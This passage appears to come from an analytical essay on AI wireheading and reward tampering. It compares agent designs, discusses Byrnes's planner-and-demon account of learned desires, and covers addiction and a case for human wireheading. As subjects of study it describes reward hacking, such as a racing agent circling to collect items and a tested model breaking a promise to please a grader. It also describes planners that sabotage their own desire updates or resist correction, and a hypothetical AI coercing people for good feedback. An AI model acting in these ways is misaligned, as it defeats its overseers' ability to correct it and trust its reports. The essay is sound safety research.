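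Scoring a world model therefore moves part of the weakness into the model's concepts, but it is still a considerable improvement, because evidence limits what a model can contain much more than it limits what a camera can show. The robot can put any picture in front of its lens, but a model that left out stains would soon make bad predictions about sponges. Evidence doesn't determine which of the model's many accurate parts the goal refers to. Everitt and Hutter face the same difficulty, since their candidate utility functions also score states as the agent represents them, and they list it among their open problems.

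### The designs compared

In the table, "no motive" means that the agent gains nothing from the failure if the design's assumptions hold. The agent may still be able to cause the failure, or may cause it by accident. The entries for ontological capture are inferences, because none of these designs comes with a theorem about it.

| Design | Input tampering | Goal rewriting | Feedback tampering | Ontological capture | Main cost |
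|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the inferred world | No motive, if the agent needs to keep observing | No motive, if it judges changes by its present goal | Doesn't apply unless the goal is learned | Exposed where the description meets the model | Designers must describe the goal before they know the model |
| Value reinforcement learning | No motive, for a single action | Not covered | Partly covered: the agent can't bias its beliefs, but might settle them early | Exposed through how it represents states | Two sets of beliefs must agree whenever the sensor works |
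| Judge by the present reward function | Not covered | No motive, though a realistic agent guards its goal | No motive if it ignores later changes; otherwise it may avoid correction | Exposed if the function reads the world model | A choice between resisting accidents and accepting correction |
| Treat intention as a hidden fact | Not covered without a further design | No motive, if it also judges by its present learning process | No motive to mislead, but a motive to extract information | Exposed through its concept of what the owner intends | Designers must specify how feedback depends on intention |
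| Counterfactual reward | Not covered without a further design | No motive | No motive to change what people say | Exposed through its model of what they would have said | Heavy computation, and the agent may ignore real corrections |
| Decoupled approval | No motive, if tampering shifts all answers equally | Not covered if the new function ignores the question | No motive, if influence shifts all answers equally | Less exposed, because the supervisor's concepts set the score | The supervisor must foresee where each action leads |

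## Drives made of many learned values

Most people don't wirehead, even though nobody built any of those designs into them and they know that drugs and electrodes can stimulate their reward system. The most likely explanation is that people want many things besides reward, and they would lose most of those things by wireheading.

### How a sign of reward becomes a desire

Herd and colleagues explain that anything that predicts a reward can become rewarding in itself. Newborn babies have no interest in money, for example, but it predicts food and comfort, and many people end up wanting it for its own sake. The neuroscientist Read Montague calls this ability to learn new values a human "superpower". The values people learn are also unpredictable, and some people come to care about collecting stamps while their neighbours go hungry.

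In *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, Byrnes argues that all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the brain's inborn rewards. But the origin of a desire is different from its object. A woman may have come to love her brother because he was fun to play with, but she now wants him to be well.

Tomasik uses a formula to show how such desires affect a decision to wirehead. A person's utility might be

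own happiness + 0.5 × each child's happiness + 0.5 × brother's + 0.3 × spouse's + 0.1 × best friend's

Suppose the woman has two children and considers entering Nozick's experience machine. Entering would raise her happiness by 4 points, lower her husband's and each child's by 4, and lower her brother's and best friend's by 1. The total change is 4 − 1.2 − 2 − 2 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −1.8, so she refuses. Tomasik adds that people also care about things like justice, knowledge and art, which would count further against the machine.

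However, a sum like this doesn't rule out wireheading. The woman would accept if she had no children, or if the machine raised her happiness by 6 points instead of 4.

### A planner and a demon

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes them as a learning subsystem, which learns from experience, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies the goals and reward signals. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he explains model-based reinforcement learning as a partnership between a planner that has desires and a "little demon" that edits them:

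1. The planner builds a world model from experience.
2. It attaches a degree of desire to the things in that model.
3. It chooses the plan it finds most desirable.
4. When a reward arrives, the demon compares it with how desirable the situation seemed, and edits the desires to reduce the difference.

If the kitchen robot gives mopping the hall a desirability of 10 and mopping brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers that desirability. The demon is a simple learning rule that has no concept of halls or mops. It may just adjust the desirability of whatever the robot is thinking about at the time.

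The planner can't use the reward function to score an imagined plan, so it has to rely on its desires, which are about things like clean floors. The planner and the demon together tend towards higher reward, but the planner itself generally pursues something else. Turner's objection that reward needn't become an agent's goal covered only model-free training, and Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion for agents that plan.

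The planner can want reward for its own sake only if its world model includes the concept "my reward signal" and the demon has made that concept desirable. One of the two main reasons Byrnes gives for why this may not happen is timing. If the demon mostly credits thoughts that come just before an unexpected reward, it is more likely to credit the thought of unwrapping a sweet than the thought of the reward signal that follows.

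The other reason, which he calls "finders keepers", is that the demon acts only when a reward differs from what the agent expected. A standard learning rule makes this precise:

change in desire = learning rate × (reward received − reward predicted)

Suppose sweets bring a child a reward of 10 and the learning rate is 0.5. Her desire for sweets rises from 0 to 5 after the first one, then to 7.5 after the second, and eventually settles close to 10. Years later she learns that sweets produce a certain signal in her brain, and thinks about the signal while eating one. She already expects a reward of 10 and gets 10, so the thought of the signal gains no value. If she had thought about the signal with every sweet from the beginning, the sweets and the signal would each have ended with a value of about 5.

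This protects someone who only learns about a shortcut, but not someone who tries it. If the same person expects a reward of 10 and an electrode gives her 100, the difference is 90, and the learning process makes whatever she is thinking about, probably the button, much more desirable.

Byrnes therefore expects many agents to have what he calls a weak wireheading drive, meaning they want more reward when other things are equal. An agent with a strong drive wants only reward. He suggests that almost all people have at most a weak drive, which is less dangerous because it competes with other desires, as in Tomasik's formula. For an artificial agent, he suggests finding the concept of the reward signal in its world model and fixing that concept's desirability at neutral, though this would require much better tools for reading such models.

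A commenter on the essay agrees that reinforcement learners needn't plan for reward, but points out that the usual analysis still applies to agents built to plan for it. The two kinds of agent may also differ less than Byrnes suggests. The planner he describes learns to predict reward, and if its predictions generalise well enough, they will correctly assign a high value to pressing a reward button it has never touched. So it matters how the agent's predictions generalise, as well as whether it can consult the reward function. Byrnes says only that a robot might or might not want to grab the button.

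### When the planner notices the demon

Later rewards can remove a desire as well as create one. Byrnes wouldn't mind if his taste in ice cream changed from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. An artificial planner that understood its own design would have the same worry, and he expects that it would sabotage the demon by default. This is the argument for goal preservation, applied to learned desires instead of a single utility function.

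A planner might tolerate the demon if one of its desires were for the demon to keep working. Byrnes considers this desire one aspect of accepting correction, but suspects that designers would need to see inside the agent to produce it reliably.

He also describes a design that would make desires easier to inspect and change. When a person considers a plan, parts of her brain predict simple consequences, such as whether it will lead to eating a lot of food. The steering subsystem then sets how much each consequence is worth at the moment. It adds points for food when she is hungry and subtracts them when she is full, without any retraining. With a similar design, the owner of a kitchen robot could stop it valuing speed by changing a setting, but a robot with plans for next week would have a reason to take control of that setting.

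### Shaping desires too little or too much

If later rewards make an agent's desires worse, a designer could try to stop rewards from changing those desires after a certain point. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that both stopping the changes and letting them continue are dangerous.

An agent whose desires keep changing to fit the reward function will eventually fit the function's mistakes as well. The Next Web gives a simple example from 2016, when researchers trained an AI to play a racing game and rewarded it for collecting items along the track. It learned to skid in an endless circle, collecting items, and never finished the race. In a more capable agent, the same process could be much worse. Byrnes imagines an AI whose reward depends partly on human feedback and that kidnaps people's families to force them to give good feedback.

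Suppose instead that the kitchen robot's designers switch off the demon once the robot wants clean counters. The robot can still learn facts about the world, but its desires no longer change. Then its owner buys a counter with a living film of bacteria that eats grease and keeps harmful germs away. It is unclear whether this counter is clean, because only some of the things the robot associates with "clean" apply to it.

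A person would think about the film in several ways and notice how she felt about it. Byrnes points out that an agent without human reactions has nothing comparable to guide it. It might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace "clean" with new concepts that it has no feelings about, and become indifferent to the subject. An ontological crisis is an extreme case of this problem.

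People may underestimate the problem because they decide whether a phrase like "human flourishing" applies to a situation by whether the situation seems good to them. The phrase therefore seems easy to apply to new cases, but they are supplying the judgement themselves.

A commenter doubts that artificial agents are as badly off as Byrnes thinks, because language models can already reason about fairly unfamiliar moral cases using intuitions from somewhere in their training. The commenter also argues that people learn much of their morality from culture, since for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even when they saw slaves suffer every day. Byrnes partly anticipated the point about language models in a footnote, noting that books and websites are full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a strange scenario may not be new to a model. This is a fair point about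 current tests, but it makes the dispute hard to settle, because any scenario that people can write down may resemble something in the training data.

Stopping the demon early doesn't guarantee that the agent will have the right desire, either. Byrnes expects the agent to learn "don't get caught misleading people" first, rather than learning "don't mislead people" and only later learning to exploit the gaps in that rule, because what it can observe is people's annoyance when they catch it.

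More selective methods might work better. On his account, human compassion depends on a learned model that changes only when other people are physically present. So someone who cheats an absent friend and gets away with it doesn't automatically learn to care less about friends.

An agent can also choose to avoid experiences that would change its desires. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". He imagines a man halfway through a long campaign to prevent nuclear war who turns down a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. An AI could protect its desires more directly by changing its own learning rates, which helps if those desires are good and does harm if they are bad.

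Byrnes's comparison shows why copying the human design is harder than giving an agent many desires, because the designer also has to decide which experiences may change those desires. He doesn't claim to have a solution.

### Many weak constraints

A large number of learned associations might itself keep an agent's concepts steady. Loosemore (2014) makes this argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* against well-known scenarios in which a powerful AI with the goal of making people happy covers the galaxy in tiny pictures of smiling faces or puts everyone on a dopamine drip.

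Loosemore thinks these scenarios assume an AI that reasons with explicit statements and has a goal written in the same form, so that one bad definition can ruin everything. His alternative, which he calls "swarm relaxation", is a system of many small elements that adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Its idea of happiness would be connected to its ideas of friendship, consent, health and thousands of other things, so a smiling molecule would fit a few of these connections but violate most.

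A numerical example shows why this could work. Suppose a concept depends on 100 constraints, each with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong in a new situation, and the agent misjudges the situation only if more than half are wrong. The chance of a misjudgement is far below one in a billion if the errors are independent, but 10 per cent if all the constraints fail together.

The main objection is that the errors may well be connected. An agent that has learned about happiness entirely from films might be wrong in the same way about friendship and consent. Ontological capture strengthens this objection, because a drive that is easier to satisfy under lenient concepts pushes the agent to loosen every constraint. Having many values therefore protects well against random mistakes but much less against biased ones.

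Existing systems also provide some evidence. Loosemore says swarm relaxation has more in common with neural networks than with logic, and language models are neural networks. The late-stage model that Højmark and colleagues tested still usually broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. Spreading concepts over many connections evidently isn't enough to stop a model from being dishonest to please a grader.

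Loosemore also claims that even a badly designed logical AI would make itself safe. It would know that its reasoning can go wrong, notice that this conflicts with its total confidence in its conclusions, and rebuild itself as a swarm system. This seems too optimistic. Knowing that it makes mistakes gives an agent a reason to check whether a plan will produce smiling faces. But if smiling faces really are its goal, it has made no mistake about what it wants, and the programmers' objections don't give it a reason to want something else.

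### The dilemma of learned and hardwired goals

Herd and colleagues interpret Loosemore's proposal as a system in which very many concepts have their own value, so a change in one can't change the whole system much. They think something similar happens in people. A believer who loses her faith can still want to help the poor because helping has become rewarding in itself. If she were instead driven by a hardwired goal of obeying God, helping the poor would lose its purpose as soon as she stopped believing.

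But the process that gives helping its own value could do the same for anything else that accompanies reward. The designer therefore faces a dilemma:

| Problem | Many learned values | A few hardwired goals |
|---|---|---|
| The world model changes | The other values soften the effect | The effect may be catastrophic |
| The agent's values drift | Likely | Eliminated |
| The agent rewrites its goals | More likely | Less likely |
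| The agent counts a simulation as the real thing | More likely, because value spreads to whatever is similar | Less likely, if the definition excludes simulations |
| Choosing what to think about | Quick, because the agent can use learned estimates of value | Slow, because the agent has to predict what each option leads to |

The obvious compromise is to hardwire a goal of checking with people before doing anything unusual. Herd and colleagues consider this moderately promising, but, as with the diamond machine, the agent's idea of whom to ask can change. If the definition of whom to obey were rigid instead, someone could take control of the agent by fitting it.

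They originally found the human design attractive because they thought most people are probably kind enough to use great power fairly well. This argument takes a generous view of people and relies on an artificial agent acquiring similar values, which would presumably require similar inborn rewards. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes discusses how to put such drives into an AI's source code, but nobody has yet built such an agent.

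Stopping the demon would combine parts of both columns. An agent could learn many values and then keep them fixed, which would prevent further drift and preserve some of the protection of having many values. It would still have to decide what its old values mean in an unfamiliar world, as with the bacteria on the counter.

### Which minds would wirehead?

Tomasik suggests that the likelihood of wireheading depends on how a mind represents the world and what it wants:

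| Kind of mind | How it might wirehead | What makes this less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reinforcement learner | By accident, like a light-seeking robot that presses against a bulb forever | It can't work out how to do it on purpose |
| Agent that wants only its own happiness, judged from its beliefs | By acquiring pleasant false beliefs | It can't change its beliefs at will |
| Agent that also wants things for the outside world | Through a faulty update to its beliefs or code | It sees that wireheading would defeat its present desires |

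Evolution will also tend to favour animals that don't find a drug very rewarding if that drug is common where they live. Boredom helps too, because it stops animals from using a single source of reward until they die of thirst.

Beliefs give only partial protection, even in people. Someone running from a predator can't decide to believe that she is relaxing on a beach. But people can change their beliefs indirectly, by joining a cult because they expect its members to convince them, or by turning to a favourite news source to explain away an awkward fact. An AI that can write to its own memory doesn't need such indirect methods.

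Tomasik nevertheless expects sophisticated AIs to guard their goals more carefully than people do, because an AI can store its goals digitally and correct errors in the copies. This argument is more convincing for a goal written as a formula than for thousands of learned desires, where it may be hard to tell an error from an ordinary change of mind.

When Tomasik asked Schmidhuber in 2014 whether AIs were likely to wirehead, Schmidhuber replied that the ones that did not would survive. That may be true in the long run, but we can infer little from it about how often a newly built AI will wirehead. Tomasik is unsure of his own conclusion and says experiments may prove it wrong.

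*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) takes the more radical view that the important difference is between living and artificial agents. It argues that real desire depends on the way living things use energy to produce their own actions, and that simulated agents lack such desire. On this view, their lack of real motivation predicts failures like reward hacking. But being alive doesn't prevent wireheading, since some rats and people keep pressing a button that stimulates their own brains.

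### A case for wireheading

Most writers treat wireheading as a failure, but Gómez Emilsson argues in *Wireheading Done Right* that a version of it would be desirable for people. He applies the word to beings who have changed their reward systems to be always happy, and he agrees that existing methods are bad.

Drugs fail because the body adapts to them. Each dose has less effect than the last, and stopping produces the opposite of the original feeling. Someone who uses a drug to stay calm ends up with constant low-level anxiety. Brain electrodes seem to avoid both problems, but they can lead people to neglect everything else. Stimulants also reinforce whatever the user is doing at the time, so a person on methamphetamine may repeat one pleasant activity for tens of hours.

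He also warns against the opposite mistake, in which people care so much about competing that they no longer mind how they feel. To avoid both extremes, he proposes rotating through three kinds of happiness. An energetic kind in the morning would make a creative or spiritual kind easier to feel in the afternoon. This would lead to deep relaxation at night, which would make the energetic kind easier to feel again. Each kind would weaken with use, so nobody would get stuck in it. He also requires that people keep an accurate picture of the world and remain able to earn a living.

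Whether this counts as wireheading in the sense used here depends on what the person wanted beforehand. If she wanted to be happier and still writes her novel and looks after her children, she got what she wanted. The proposal is closer to treating a low mood than to the experience machine.

But if she feels wonderful every morning whatever she does, she can't use the feeling to judge whether the morning's work is any good. In Byrnes's terms, the demon would also credit whatever she happened to be doing, so she might come to love writing bad chapters. The plan would work better if her mood still rose and fell with events but never became unpleasant. Gómez Emilsson mentions "gradients of bliss", but the daily timetable in his example doesn't obviously leave room for them.

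### What addiction shows

Foresight keeps Hibbard away from methamphetamine. It works best before a person starts taking a drug, because repeated use changes the desires they judge the drug by.

The older desires often survive. Herd and colleagues mention people who go from hating drugs to using them and later back again. In the meantime the old and new desires conflict, and Byrnes expects such conflicts in any agent whose desires come from a simple learning rule. The same plan can seem attractive or unattractive depending on how the agent thinks about it. A smoker can want to stop for her children's sake and still be unable to resist the next cigarette.

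Resistance also seems to depend on how well the rest of a person's life is going. According to Gómez Emilsson, people with electrodes feel compelled to stimulate themselves when they are suffering, but can put it off when they already feel good. A possible reason, based on Tomasik's formula, is that a person who is lonely and in pain gains more from pressing the button and has less to lose. An artificial agent that constantly fails at its task might be in a similar position.

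Most people refuse drugs, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Existing drugs are poor at providing pleasure over the long term, so someone who refuses heroin may be refusing illness, debt and withdrawal. Herd and colleagues point out that an agent able to modify its own reward system would have something like a euphoric drug whose only real drawback is that it would displace the agent's other goals. Very few people have ever had to refuse such a drug.

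People can also keep away from drugs. Someone who has given up heroin can move to a town where she doesn't know any dealers, but an agent that can edit its own reward signal can do so at any time. If it makes 1,000 decisions a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of giving in at each, it has about a 31 per cent chance of giving in at least once within a year.
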